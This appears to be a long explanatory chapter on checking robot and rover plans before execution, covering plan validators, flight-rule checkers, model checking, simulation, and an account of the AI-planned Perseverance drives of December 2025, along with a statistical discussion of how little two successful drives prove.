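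Some commands on the menu turn out to be impossible. Bauer and colleagues explain that planning every movement in advance would take too long, so the software checks only the logical steps before it offers a command. The robot plans the movement after the astronaut has chosen a command. If it can't find a movement that works, it stays still and reports that it cannot comply. This is safe, but the astronaut then has to work out what went wrong.

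*Cosmic Troubleshooting* (Filthaut, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an outside view of the robot would help. It gave 42 people screenshots of 12 planning problems, such as an object out of reach or an obstacle in the way. The half who saw the view from the robot's camera identified 55 per cent of the causes, while the half who saw a computer-generated view of the robot from outside identified 83 per cent. The group with the outside view also chose fewer harmful or time-wasting responses (11 per cent, compared with 22), though that difference could be due to chance.

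In a second test, 16 DLR employees each used one of the two views to carry out a simulated repair. Those with the outside view reported a lower workload, averaging 24.5 on NASA's workload scale against 41.0 for the others. Seven of the 16 belonged to the system's development team, so they may not be typical users. The software draws the outside view from the robot's own model, so, as with PickNik's preview, an operator still needs the real video to notice an object the robot has not detected.

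Changing modes creates other errors. Rollin' Justin accepts only one kind of control at a time. It ignores the joystick while it performs a task by itself, and choosing a task from the menu ends direct control. In an early version, the robot's hand jumped to match the operator's gripper as soon as direct control of the arm began. If the gripper was open, the robot could have dropped what it was holding. The hand now stays still until the operator's gripper passes through the matching position. If the robot is holding an object, the hand also stays locked until the operator unlocks it from the menu.

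Finally, the menu may lack the action the operator needs. Mission control can add it, but perhaps too late for an urgent problem. A filter that seems protective can also make an emergency worse. Leidner and colleagues suggest that a robot might refuse commands during a spacewalk if the astronaut's oxygen ran critically low. The astronaut could not then send it for a spare oxygen bottle. Mission planners should exempt "stop" and calls for help from every filter, and give the operator some form of direct control for problems the menu does not cover.

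### Screen or voice for the rover

For the errand with the sample box, each method has different strengths:

| Part of the task | By voice | On a screen |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the box | The rover may have to ask which one | The astronaut taps it |
| Setting the distance from the cable | Easy to leave out | The screen can require a number |
| Asking for something unusual | Possible, though the rover may misunderstand | Possible only if the menu includes it |
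| Working at the same time | Hands and eyes stay free | Needs a hand and a look at the screen |
| Likely slip | A misheard word | A mistaken tap |
| Stopping the rover | Quick if the rover hears the word | Quick if the button is always in reach |

The two work well together. The astronaut could say the whole sentence, and the suit's wrist display could then prompt only for what is missing. It would outline boxes 1 and 3, wait for a tap, and then prompt for the distance from the cable. The distance field should start empty, because an astronaut in a hurry might accept a suggested 0.5 metres without thinking about the loose loop of cable.

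The display could then draw the route on a map and shade a strip on each side of the cable where the rover will not drive. If the loose loop lay outside the shaded area, the astronaut could see this and widen the strip. The map should also show the return drive.

A map still cannot show which box holds the samples. The display would need an inventory to label the outlines "box 1: samples" and "box 3: empty", and someone would have to update the inventory whenever the crew filled or emptied a box.

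## Checking a plan against the rules

Once the astronaut has chosen a box and set a distance from the cable, the rover's planning software can produce a complete plan. Another program can then check that plan without moving the rover. This step, called verification, tests the plan only against the written specification.

### The model and the validator

The check needs a model with three parts. The state is a list of facts and numbers that describe the situation, such as "the gripper is empty" or "the charge is 60 per cent". The actions are the things the robot can do, each with its preconditions and effects. The goal is a list of facts that must hold at the end.

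A plan validator starts from the initial state and works through the plan:

1. It takes the next action and tests the preconditions against the current state. If one of them does not hold, the plan fails.
2. It applies the action's effects, which produces a new state.
3. It tests any limits that must hold throughout, such as a minimum charge.
4. It repeats these steps until no actions remain.
5. It tests whether the final state contains the goal.

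Engineers often write such models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and the committee of the first international planning competition proposed as a common standard in 1998. In PDDL, the rover's action for picking up a box might look like this:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?b - box ?p - place)
  :precondition (and (rover-at ?p) (box-at ?b ?p) (gripper-empty))
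  :effect (and (holding ?b) (not (box-at ?b ?p))
               (not (gripper-empty)) (decrease (charge) 5)))
```

The names with question marks are placeholders, so one definition covers every box and every place.

*Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2005) describes VAL, a plan validator for the planning language PDDL that checked several thousand plans at the third planning competition. Engineers can also use VAL to check what a line of PDDL means, by writing a short plan that depends on that line and seeing whether VAL accepts it. This is useful because the formal definition of a planning language is hard to read, and few people understand one in every detail.

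### Checking the rover's charge

Suppose the rover has a charge of 60 per cent, and a flight rule says that the charge must not fall below 20. The plan has four actions. The table shows the charge after each one, for three different starting levels:

| Action | Cost | Starting at 60 | Starting at 70 | Starting at 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the box | 15 | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| Pick up the box | 5 | 40 | 50 | 55 |
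| Drive to the lander | 30 | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| Put down the box | 5 | – | 15 | 20 |

With the actual charge, the battery falls from 60 per cent to 45, 40 and then 10, and the validator rejects the plan at the third action. If an engineer added only the 10 points needed to fix the reported fault, the plan would fail at the fourth action. The four actions use 55 points in total, so the rover needs 75 per cent at the start.

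If the rover charges to 75 per cent but the plan names box 3, the empty one, the plan can still pass. Boxes 1 and 3 stand side by side, so the rover uses the same amount of charge for either. The rover is next to box 3 when it picks it up, its gripper is empty and its charge never drops below 20 per cent. If the goal is "a sample box is at the lander", the plan achieves the goal and the validator accepts the plan. If a mistaken tap on the screen made the goal itself name box 3, the plan would pass that test too.

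### When conditions change during an action

The table makes a single subtraction for what each action uses. But a solar-powered robot charges and discharges at the same time, so its battery could dip below the limit during an action and recover before the action ends. VAL can detect this by solving equations based on the rates of change given in the model and checking whether a quantity ever crosses its limit.

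Howey and colleagues needed this for Beagle 2, a small Mars lander with a jointed arm. The lander was to run close to its power limits. Its landing failed in December 2003, so their plans never ran on Mars. But they used the lander's operations to develop a planning tool around VAL, and the model grew from just over 50 actions to nearly 70.

In one example, a plan calls for photographing a rock from close up and then examining it with a microscope. VAL finds two unmet conditions: the microscope is out of focus, and the arm is not at the rock. The tool adds a focusing step and an arm movement, but it first places the movement too late and then in the middle of the close-up, when the arm has to stay still. The plan passes after the tool moves the close-up 99 seconds earlier and delays the arm movement and the two steps after it by 66 seconds.

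The tool needed several rounds because VAL's advice covers only the condition that failed. If an action requires A and B, and B is missing, the advice is to make B true. If it requires A or B and neither holds, the advice lists both as options. VAL does not check whether a repair will break something else in the plan. The tool also pauses after each round so a person can accept or change the repair.

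The finished plan failed when Howey and colleagues rechecked it with the battery close to its minimum. Early in the morning, the instruments would have drawn more power than the solar panels supplied. Starting everything later in the day would have solved the problem, but the tool could not make that change by itself.

### Flight rules that software can check

A plan can be physically possible and still break a flight rule. NASA JPL's *FRESH* describes a program that checks command sequences against these rules. Many rules at JPL exist because engineers found a fault during development and did not fully fix it, or decided to live with an oddity in the design. A mission can have thousands of rules, far too many to check by hand in the time available.

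Most flight rules fit one of a few patterns, at least in part. For the rover, they might look like this:

| What the rule restricts | Example |
|---|---|
| A command in a certain condition | Do not send DRIVE while the arm is extended |
| A command with certain settings | Do not send DRIVE at more than 0.3 metres per second while the rover is carrying a box |
| The time between two commands | Do not send DRIVE within 10 seconds after GRIP if the rover is on a slope |

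A program can easily find a command and read its settings, but it may have no way to determine whether the rover is on a slope. FRESH therefore filters out rules that cannot apply. If the day's sequence contains no GRIP command, FRESH can clear the rule about GRIP without any information about the slope. Often only 20 to 50 rules remain for people to consider, and they can settle many of these quickly because they already know the spacecraft's condition.

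FRESH reads commands without simulating them. It checks one sequence at a time, so it could miss a breach of the ten-second rule if GRIP and DRIVE were in separate sequences that ran in parallel. It also cannot measure the gap between two commands if the sequence tells the rover to wait for an event instead of giving a time. For complex timing, JPL uses a digital twin, a detailed software copy of the spacecraft that runs the commands.

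Missions use tools that vary in how much they automate. The checker for the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter performs more than 50 checks, according to Tech Briefs, but some only summarise the sequence for a person to inspect.

The rule about the power cable does not fit the patterns well, because it concerns the whole route. Two waypoints on opposite sides of the cable can each be three metres from it, and so meet a two-metre limit, even though the straight line between them crosses the cable. The program has to calculate the shortest distance between the cable and any part of the route, allowing for half the rover's width.

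### Commands that need two steps

Some commands could do serious harm if sent by mistake. NASA's *SWE-134* requires that no single event or action in safety-critical or mission-critical software start a known hazard. The software must reject out-of-sequence commands if executing them could cause a hazard, and it must check the prerequisites of every safety-critical command. An operator must take at least two independent actions to override a software function. A separate NASA requirement requires the operator's confirmation before any critical, hazardous, irreversible or destructive command.

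For explosive devices on spacecraft, NASA defines an "arm" step that prepares the firing circuit and a "fire" command that then sends power to the explosive. Ideally, separate equipment does the arming, presumably so that one fault cannot trigger both steps.

The rover could treat driving across the power cable the same way. The astronaut would send ARM CROSSING, then CROSS. The rover would reject CROSS if it had not received ARM CROSSING in the last 30 seconds, and any other command in between would cancel the armed state.

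The two actions have to be independent to be of much use. If an astronaut makes each one by accident once in 200 times, and the accidents are unrelated, both will happen only once in 40,000 times. But if both actions use the same button, a glove that bumps it twice could trigger both in a single accident. NASA's guidance therefore suggests using different kinds of input, such as a touchscreen and a physical button, or separate windows on the screen.

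A stored sequence can bypass this protection if it contains both ARM CROSSING and CROSS, because the operator then sends them with one action. The plan checker should reject any such file, so that someone has to send CROSS separately. Separate steps don't prevent a mistaken decision to cross, since an astronaut who wrongly believes that the cable is out of use will carefully carry out both.

### Writing rules about time

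"Keep clear of the cable" applies at every moment of the trip, while "take the box to the lander" describes something that has to happen at some point. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for such statements. It adds symbols for time to ordinary logic, including □ for "now and always" and ◇ for "now or at some later point". With the distance and the box settled, the astronaut's command becomes two formulas:

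□ (distance from the cable ≥ 2 m)

◇ (box 1 is at the lander)

The specification needs both formulas, because a rover that never moves satisfies the one about the cable, and a rover that drives over the cable can still satisfy the one about the box. The formula about the box also remains true if the rover delivers the box and then carries it away. To require that the box stays at the lander, an engineer would write ◇□ (box 1 is at the lander), which means that from some point on, the box is always at the lander. Neither version sets a deadline, so the rover could take a year to deliver the box and still satisfy both.

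### Searching every reachable state

A validator follows a plan through one expected course of events, but the astronaut may walk in front of the rover, or a colleague may call the rover away. Model checking covers every course of events the model allows. A model checker starts with the initial state and lists every state that could come next, then every state that could follow those, until it finds no new ones. If it reaches a state that breaks a rule, it reports the steps that led there, which engineers call a counterexample. For a formula with ◇, it looks for an endless sequence of states in which the required event never happens, such as a rover repeatedly turning back to recharge and never delivering the box.

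The number of states grows quickly. If the rover can be in three places with its gripper empty or full, and the astronaut can be in four places, there are 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 combinations. Adding the charge in whole percentage points multiplies that by 101, to 2,424. Each further yes-or-no fact doubles the total, and 20 such facts alone produce more than a million combinations.

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) explains that model checking can be worth the effort because it can examine every state of a model, whereas simulation only samples them. Experiments with people cover even fewer situations because they are expensive and must be safe for the volunteers. The paper recommends combining all three methods, since a formal model leaves out much of the detail that simulations and experiments include.

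### Checking an astronaut and a rover as a team

In *Formal Verification of Astronaut-Rover Teams for Planetary Surface Operations*, Webster, Dennis and colleagues applied model checking to a rover that helps an astronaut at a planetary outpost. They wrote the model in Brahms, a language from NASA's Ames Research Center for describing how people and machines work together. Several of the rover's tasks came from NASA's 1999 field tests in the Mojave Desert.

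The modelled astronaut can build things, survey rocks, leave or enter the habitat, ask the rover to film an activity, or do something that does not involve the rover. Each activity has a 25 per cent chance of being taken up. That figure affects simulations but not the proof, because a model checker checks both possibilities whenever the chance is between 0 and 100 per cent. If the astronaut changes activity, the rover stops its current task and responds.

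Webster and colleagues translated the model automatically into a form that the model checker SPIN can read. They then tested four requirements, all of the form "whenever the astronaut does this, the rover will eventually do that":

| Whenever the astronaut … | … the rover will eventually … | States examined | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| does something without the rover | aim to survey rocks alone | 1,348,495 | 37.9 s |
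| plans construction work | aim to help with it | 1,160,503 | 31.7 s |
| decides to leave the habitat | send video | 1,498,157 | 70.3 s |
| is inside the habitat | aim to monitor the habitat | 1,105,121 | 30.4 s |

All four held. The largest check used about 10 gigabytes of memory.

Webster and colleagues also confirmed that the modelled astronaut takes up each of six activities. This matters because an "if … then" requirement is automatically true when the "if" part never happens. If a programming mistake had kept the astronaut in the habitat, the requirement about leaving it would have passed without being tested.

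The proofs establish less than a reader might expect from the requirements. "Eventually" has no time limit, so the formula about leaving the habitat would hold even if the video started after the astronaut was outside. Three of the formulas cover only the rover's goals, not whether it achieves them. A rover could form the goal of helping with construction and then get stuck in sand on the way.

The first version of the model covered a 12-hour working day and was too complex to check in a reasonable time. Webster and colleagues cut the day to five hours, arguing that the other seven only repeated the same choices. The shorter day is reasonable for testing how the rover responds to each activity. It would be risky for testing anything that builds up over a day, such as wear or battery drain, because a fault might first appear after the fifth hour.

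### Repeating the check as the work proceeds

NASA has tried planning and checking together on a real robot arm in a mock-up of a space station laboratory. The arm took test tubes from a freezer, left them to thaw, spun some of them in a centrifuge and photographed them under a microscope. *Autonomous Robotics Manipulation for In-space Intra-Vehicle Activity* (Azimi, Zemler and Morris) describes the first version, which used a PDDL model with about ten actions and 50 kinds of fact. The planner usually found a good plan within seconds, but when the number of tubes rose from four to five, it sometimes ran out of time or found no plan.

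*Integrating Task Planning with Robust Execution for Autonomous Robotic Manipulation in Space*, by Zemler, Azimi and colleagues, adds a program called the Plan Viability Checker. Before each action, the program copies the current record of the world and applies the effects of all the remaining actions to the copy, testing preconditions and time limits as it goes. This repeats the validator's loop from the latest state. If the rest of the plan no longer works, the system makes a new one.

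The team tested this while the arm was working by making a photograph take longer than planned, closing the centrifuge lid unexpectedly or setting off a fire alarm. They also simulated a loss of the radio link to the ground, during which the robot was not supposed to take photographs. In that case the program first tried postponing the remaining actions, which could avoid the need for a new plan.

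If the planner could not achieve all the goals before the deadline, the system dropped the least important ones and tried again. Each attempt could take 45 seconds, so reducing six goals to two took up to 2 minutes and 15 seconds. After a fire alarm, the robot put its equipment into a safe condition and planned a search for the fire in about 10 seconds.

Zemler and colleagues ran the system to its expected end more than 100 times under varying conditions. They do not say how many other runs failed, so this number does not show how reliable the system is. Checking was also easier in the mock-up because switches on the freezer and the centrifuge detected whether each was open or closed, and any unexpected change was recorded immediately. If an astronaut took a test tube from a rack without sensors, the program would check the plan as if the tube were still there.

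### When no plan can satisfy the instruction

The software may find that an instruction is impossible because the robot lacks a fact that the operator takes for granted. *Resolving Ambiguity via Dialogue to Correct Unsynthesizable Controllers for Free-Flying Robots* (Rosser, Arkin and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that looks for the missing fact and asks about it. The researchers tested it on a simulation of Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that flies inside the International Space Station.

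Their software does not check a finished plan. It generates a controller, a set of rules for what the robot should do in each situation, from a specification of the form

assumptions about the surroundings ⇒ guarantees about the robot

The software treats this as a game in which the surroundings move first and the robot responds. A controller exists only if the robot can reach its goal no matter which permitted moves the surroundings make. If none exists, the specification is unrealisable.

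The system then proceeds like this:

1. It takes a possible connection between two station modules that is missing from the robot's map.
2. It adds the connection to a copy of the map and tries again to generate a controller.
3. If that fails, it moves on to the next possible connection. If it succeeds, it asks the operator whether the connection exists.
4. After a "yes", it updates the map and the robot sets off. After a "no", it continues the search.

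The operator therefore only has to answer questions about facts that would make the task possible.

In the real station, the Harmony module lies between Kibo and Columbus. At the start of each test, the robot had the names of the three modules but no information about how they were connected:

| What the operator told the robot | Task | Questions from the robot | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
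| Both connections | Columbus to Kibo | None | About 1.4 s |
| Kibo connects to Harmony | Kibo to Columbus | Does Kibo connect to Columbus? (No) Does Harmony connect to Columbus? (Yes) | About 10 s |
| Harmony connects to Columbus | Kibo to Columbus | Does Harmony connect to Kibo? (Yes) | About 5 s |

The times do not include the fraction of a second needed to interpret each of the operator's sentences, or the time the operator spent thinking and typing. The simulated robot reached the right module in all three tests.

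These tests were very small. The language software had learned from 15 sentences containing 16 different words. The system could also add only one missing connection at a time, so if the operator had mentioned neither connection, no single true fact would have been enough. The system might have proposed a direct link between Kibo and Columbus, received a "no" and had no other link to propose.

The guarantee also depends on the operator's answers. If the operator had carelessly said "yes" to the direct link, the robot would have received a controller that was correct according to its map but led into a wall. The proof would still be valid, because "assumptions ⇒ guarantees" remains true when the assumptions are false.

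Suppose the cable blocks the rover's only mapped route to the lander, so no route can satisfy both formulas. A system like this one could propose an unmapped path and ask, "Can I get past the eastern end of the cable?" If the answer is no, the astronaut may have to relax the instruction and let the rover cross the cable. Rosser and colleagues' system cannot suggest that, because it changes only the description of the surroundings, not the operator's instruction.

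### How the check fails

A wrong model is probably the most common problem for a robot on another world. If the drive to the lander crosses soft ground and uses 40 points of charge instead of 30, the rover will break the 20 per cent limit even though its plan passed every test. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) explains that every Mars rover mission has struggled to predict how much of its resources an activity will use. Operators have traditionally used cautious estimates. If the rover's engineers add a fifth to every estimate, the plan needs 66 points instead of 55, and the required starting charge rises from 75 to 86 per cent. On most days the rover would be waiting for energy it did not need. Perseverance has used an onboard planner since October 2023 to reduce this waste.

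A model can also lack a value for the situation the robot is in. Azimi and colleagues found this problem when they considered cancelling an action halfway. If the arm stops while it is opening the centrifuge, the lid is neither open nor closed, and the robot is still holding it. If the model allows only "open" and "closed", either value would be false. They recommended having the robot complete or reverse the movement if possible, and adding the value "unknown".

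Missing rules are harder to notice because the check reports no error. Flight rules often come from problems engineers have already seen, so if no wheel has yet caught in a loose loop of cable, there may be no rule about loops. A hazard analysis, in which a team systematically works out what could go wrong, can reveal some of these gaps. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) derives formal requirements from such an analysis for a robot that helps people get dressed. It also notes that an earlier set of standard requirements for mobile robots did not explicitly include the human team member. A rover could satisfy every rule in such a set and still drive at the astronaut.

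Delivering the wrong box is an example of a wrong goal. If the goal were "the samples are at the lander" and the model recorded the contents of each box, the validator would reject a plan to deliver box 3, as long as the crew kept the inventory up to date.

Finally, a model may have too many states to search. Engineers then have to simplify it, as Webster and colleagues did by shortening the day. For the rover, engineers could record the charge in steps of 5 points, which leaves 21 possible values instead of 101. To stay safe, they would have to round up the charge that each action uses. A drive that uses 31 points would count as 35, so the plan would need a starting charge of 80 per cent to pass the check, although 76 would be enough.

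## Rehearsing a plan in simulation before it is sent

A plan checker takes the charge used by each action from a fixed entry in its model. A simulator can calculate the charge from the ground that the rover has to cross. Suppose the drive from the box to the lander is 60 metres long and the checker's model gives it 30 points of charge. If part of the route is soft, the wheels will slip. Engineers calculate slip like this:

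slip = 1 − (distance travelled ÷ distance the wheels roll)

With an average slip of 20 per cent, the wheels have to roll 75 metres to cover the 60 metres. If the charge used rises in proportion, the drive uses 37.5 percentage points, and a rover that started the errand at 75 per cent would reach the lander with 17.5 per cent, below the 20 per cent limit. At 0.1 metres per second, the drive would also take 12.5 minutes instead of 10, which matters if radio contact is about to end.

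### Simulating the ground

The simulator needs a realistic figure for slip, which early tools did not provide. JPL planned the drives of Spirit and Opportunity, twin rovers that landed on Mars in 2004, with a program that calculated how the wheels and body would sit on the mapped ground but not the forces on them. *Adams-Based Rover Terramechanics and Mobility Simulator* (2013) explains that this program could not model how the rover would respond to different soils. Engineers could drive a test rover through a sandbox on Earth, but that took too long for daily planning.

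JPL later added an estimate of slip. According to Tech Briefs, the software calculated the ground's slope from the rover's stereo images. It adjusted two numbers until its predictions for earlier drives matched the rover's actual end positions as closely as possible, then used those numbers for the next drive. This works well while the soil stays the same, but on looser sand with the same slope, it would predict too little slip.

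A newer simulator, ARTEMIS, calculates how wheels press into soft soil and grip bedrock. Engineers can estimate the soil properties it needs by adjusting the model until it reproduces a past drive, so their estimates are best for soil the rover has already crossed.

### Simulating the rover's software

A digital twin of a rover can also include the software that runs on it. Perseverance's planners use SSim (Surface Simulation), which runs the rover's flight software in a simulated reconstruction of the Martian environment. This can reveal mistakes that are hard to see in a list of commands. For example, a simulator running Sojourner's software would have shown the rover carrying on after a misplaced ABORT SEQUENCE command.

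SSim takes the command sequences, a height map of the terrain, the positions of the rover's joints and the contents of its stored memory. Perseverance sends that memory to Earth as a few hundred kilobytes of compressed data, and another tool decodes it into several hundred thousand variables. The simulated rover therefore starts with the real one's current settings. SSim produces a history of the simulated rover's movements and the messages its software would generate.

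Verma and colleagues report that the robotics team runs about 60 simulations on a typical planning day, each taking around 20 seconds. Planners can move a waypoint, look at the result and try again. They also use the results to choose the tilt and suspension angles at which the rover should stop.

Engineers also use SSim to look for software faults. In fuzzing, a program generates random command sequences and runs them through the simulator until something goes wrong. Fuzzing uncovered tens of fatal bugs in the flight software before they could affect the rover on Mars.

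Real drives still went wrong. By October 2022 the team had planned 169 drives, of which 148 were completed and six never started for unrelated reasons. The other 15 ended in unexpected faults, which simulation had presumably not predicted:

| What stopped the drive | Drives |
|---|---|
| Software in an inconsistent state | 4 |
| Tilt, heading or suspension angle beyond its limit | 4 |
| Too much slip | 3 |
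| Too few visible features to track the rover's movement | 1 |
| Motor timeout | 1 |
| Software crash | 1 |
| No safe path found | 1 |

Sand contributed to at least five of these, including the motor timeout. The crash came from a race condition, an error that appears only when two parts of a program happen to run in a particular order. SSim is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same result. This helps planners compare two versions of a route but makes rare timing errors harder to find.

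### The AI-planned drives of December 2025

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed waypoints from Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. JPL's engineers had first given Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, data and experience from years of driving the rover. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude needed this context to plot waypoints effectively.

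Claude then analysed images from HiRISE, a camera orbiting Mars, along with terrain slope data, to look for bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples. Orbital maps of this kind typically show 30 to 60 centimetres per pixel, according to *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023), so a rock the size of a football would be smaller than one pixel.

Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, each about 17 to 33 pixels long at that resolution. It then critiqued the route and revised the waypoints. This review can catch an oversight, such as a segment that passes too close to a boulder, but it cannot add information that the orbital images lack.

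Next, Claude wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format originally developed for Spirit and Opportunity. JPL ran the commands through its digital twin and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars. The twin was probably SSim, since Anthropic describes it as a simulation the mission uses every day.

The figure of half a million may be the size of the rover's stored memory, which Verma and colleagues put at several hundred thousand variables, rather than a count of safety tests. Either way, it does not show how well the simulation represented the sand. JPL says the check was meant to ensure that the instructions were fully compatible with the flight software, and Anthropic adds that the simulation projected the rover's position and predicted hazards along the route.

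The rover drivers also reviewed the plans and found that they needed only minor changes. Pictures from the rover's cameras, which Claude had not been given, showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly than the orbital images did, and the drivers split that part of the route more precisely than Claude had. Neither JPL nor Anthropic says whether the revised route was simulated, though a run took only 20 seconds.

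JPL sent the plans, and Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. The second drive took two and a half hours, at an average of about 98 metres an hour. That matches the rover's average speed when avoiding obstacles by itself in its first year and a half on Mars, so the new waypoints do not seem to have slowed it down.

### How much people contributed

JPL's announcement says that the AI created a safe route "without the input of human route planners". Although Anthropic sells Claude, it gives people more credit in its own account, which includes the engineers' preparation and the drivers' correction. The caption of NASA's orbital image *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* adds that rover drivers planned the first stretch on 10 December themselves, using pictures of the ground ahead.

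The two accounts also differ on which images Claude had. JPL says Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners. That is accurate for long-range planning, which relies on orbital maps. But Rankin and colleagues explain that drivers normally plan up to the first 30 metres of a day's drive from the rover's own pictures, and Anthropic says Claude did not have the ground-level views.

Putting the accounts together gives this division of work:

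| Work | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Collecting data and driving experience for the model | JPL engineers |
| Opening stretch on 10 December | Rover drivers |
| Waypoints for the rest of the route | Claude, with minor changes by the drivers |
| Testing the commands | JPL engineers, with the digital twin |
| Exact path between waypoints | Perseverance's navigation software |

The navigation software could choose paths only inside "keep-in zones" marked on the map. Neither JPL nor Anthropic says who drew these zones. On ordinary drives, planners manually mark sand traps and other places to avoid, because the software evaluates only the shape of the ground. If people also drew the zones for the December drives, they made another important safety decision. *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* (Buntz, 2026) describes the drives as planned "with the help of"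 AI-generated waypoints, which fits the evidence better than JPL's wording.

JPL and Anthropic have described the drives in announcements and image captions, but apparently not in a technical paper. A paper could report how many routes Claude proposed, how many the engineers rejected, how far the drivers moved each waypoint and whether the simulator found any errors. Without those numbers, nobody outside the project can judge how often Claude's first attempt would have been safe.

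Anthropic also reports that the engineers estimate using Claude this way will halve the time needed to plan a route. Anthropic does not say which tasks this forecast covers, and people also spent time preparing the context and reviewing the result. A fair measurement would have drivers plan comparable routes with and without Claude, and count all the work in both cases.

### What two successful drives can show

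The December drives show that an AI model can produce waypoints that pass JPL's checks and that a rover can follow them on Mars. They reveal little about how often such a plan would fail. If each drive fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the failure rate at which that chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

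(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For two successful drives, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 78 per cent, because a method that failed that often would still succeed twice in a row about one time in 20. Nobody would expect JPL's method to be that unreliable, but confidence in it has to come from the checks and the drivers' experience rather than from the two successes.

Perseverance completed 148 of the 163 drives it started by October 2022, or about 91 per cent. At that rate, two drives in a row would both succeed 82 per cent of the time. The December result is therefore what one would expect whether Claude's waypoints were as good as the drivers', somewhat worse or somewhat better. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that AI-planned drives fail no more often than those earlier ones would take more than 30 in a row without a fault.

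Even a longer record would describe the model, simulator, drivers and navigation software working together. To measure Claude's own contribution, researchers would have to compare its unedited routes with drivers' routes over the same ground, at least in simulation.

The two drives covered 456 metres, about 1 per cent of the 45 kilometres that Perseverance had driven by October 2026. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) says that rover planners on Earth select the waypoints, so AI planning had apparently not become routine by then.

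### What 300 clean simulations prove

Engineers can run far more simulations than drives. For large n, the formula for the upper bound has a simple approximation. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. This gives

p ≈ 3/n

| Runs without a failure | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | Too few runs to use |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
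| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If a lunar rover completes an errand in 300 independent simulations without a failure, its engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate in the simulated conditions is below about 1 per cent.

The runs have to be independent. A deterministic simulator given the same plan and terrain 300 times will produce the same result 300 times, and engineers will learn no more than they would from one run. For each run, they need to randomly choose values for whatever they are unsure of, such as the rover's starting position, the softness of the soil and the weight of the box, in proportion to how likely each value is on the Moon. The 60 daily simulations for Perseverance don't count as 60 trials of a plan either, because planners use them to improve the plan as they go.

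The simulated conditions also have to include the real ones. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the soil is softer than anything in the simulations, and that the rover would then get stuck. After 300 clean runs, the bound on the overall failure rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 6%

With 3,000 clean runs, it is still about 5 per cent. Beyond a certain point, a few soil measurements are more useful than thousands of further simulations.

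Some errors appear in every run. If the map shows the power cable in its old position, or the goal wrongly specifies box 3, all 300 runs will contain the same mistake and still count as successes.

### Spirit and the hidden sand

Spirit met a hazard of this kind in 2009 when it became embedded in soft soil, and NASA eventually gave up trying to free it, as Buntz recounts. The wheels had broken through a thin crust, which looked firm enough to drive on, into loose sand. The images used for planning showed only the surface.

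Better slip-prediction software might not have helped. Engineers predicting slip from the slope and earlier drives would have mistaken the crust for the firm ground it resembled. Even a detailed model of wheels and soil would have predicted a safe drive if they had entered the properties of firm soil. Spirit's long driving record, which totalled 7.7 kilometres before the rover was lost in the Martian winter of 2010, did not reveal the danger either.

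Curiosity, which landed in 2012, met a different hazard that planners had missed. Its wheels wore much faster than expected, and the features that damaged them were too small to appear on orbital maps. According to *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility* (2024), operators linked the damage to types of terrain they could recognise from orbit, then planned routes over safer types. They also decided to avoid large fields of ripples after the rover had to turn back from a sandy place called Hidden Valley. In both cases, planners learned to avoid the hazard only after the rover had encountered it.

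Software might learn such lessons faster. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) presents a method that takes pictures of the ground ahead of Perseverance and locates where its wheels later went. The method links the look of each patch of ground to how the rover and its suspension responded, without anyone labeling the pictures. It then maps how difficult the ground ahead is likely to be, and a route planner can combine this map with the usual map of the ground's shape.

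The method also worked on a test rover on Earth, where the ground looked different from that on Mars. But that test took place mostly on flat ground with large rocks, which existing software can recognise by their shape, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would work on sand. A crust like the one that trapped Spirit would be even harder to recognise, because its appearance was misleading.

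### From simulation to ground tests to space

Each kind of test leaves something out, so Wang and colleagues propose moving from simulation to ground tests and then to space, and going back whenever the results disagree. Their review concentrates on robots in orbit, but most of the argument also applies to rovers. These are some of the tests they compare:

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves out or distorts |
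|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Many different situations, quickly and safely | Anything missing from the model |
| Air bearings, which float a robot on a thin layer of air | Nearly frictionless movement across a flat floor | Movement in other directions |
| Cables that carry a robot arm's weight | Movement and contact in three dimensions | The cables add forces of their own |
| Real hardware combined with simulated motion | Real sensors or real contact | Delays and errors in the simulated part |
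| A test hall with lunar lighting | Whether cameras cope with glare and deep shadow | Lunar gravity |

A sandbox test on Earth can make the Moon look easier to drive on than it is, because Earth's gravity affects the soil as well as the rover. A rover weighs about a sixth as much on the Moon as on Earth, so engineers might test a lighter copy that presses on the ground with the same force as the real rover would on the Moon. The grains of soil under it would still have their full Earth weight. In experiments on aircraft that briefly reproduce reduced gravity, wheels had less grip and sank deeper than they did on the ground under the same load.

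Wang and colleagues recommend leaving the robot's software unchanged when it first moves from simulation to a ground test. Adjusting it straight away may hide the difference that engineers are trying to measure. If the results disagree, engineers should compare the commands, sensor readings and movements at each moment to find out whether the cause is the physics, the sensors, the timing or the test equipment. Otherwise the software may end up compensating for test equipment, such as a cable, that will not be there in space.

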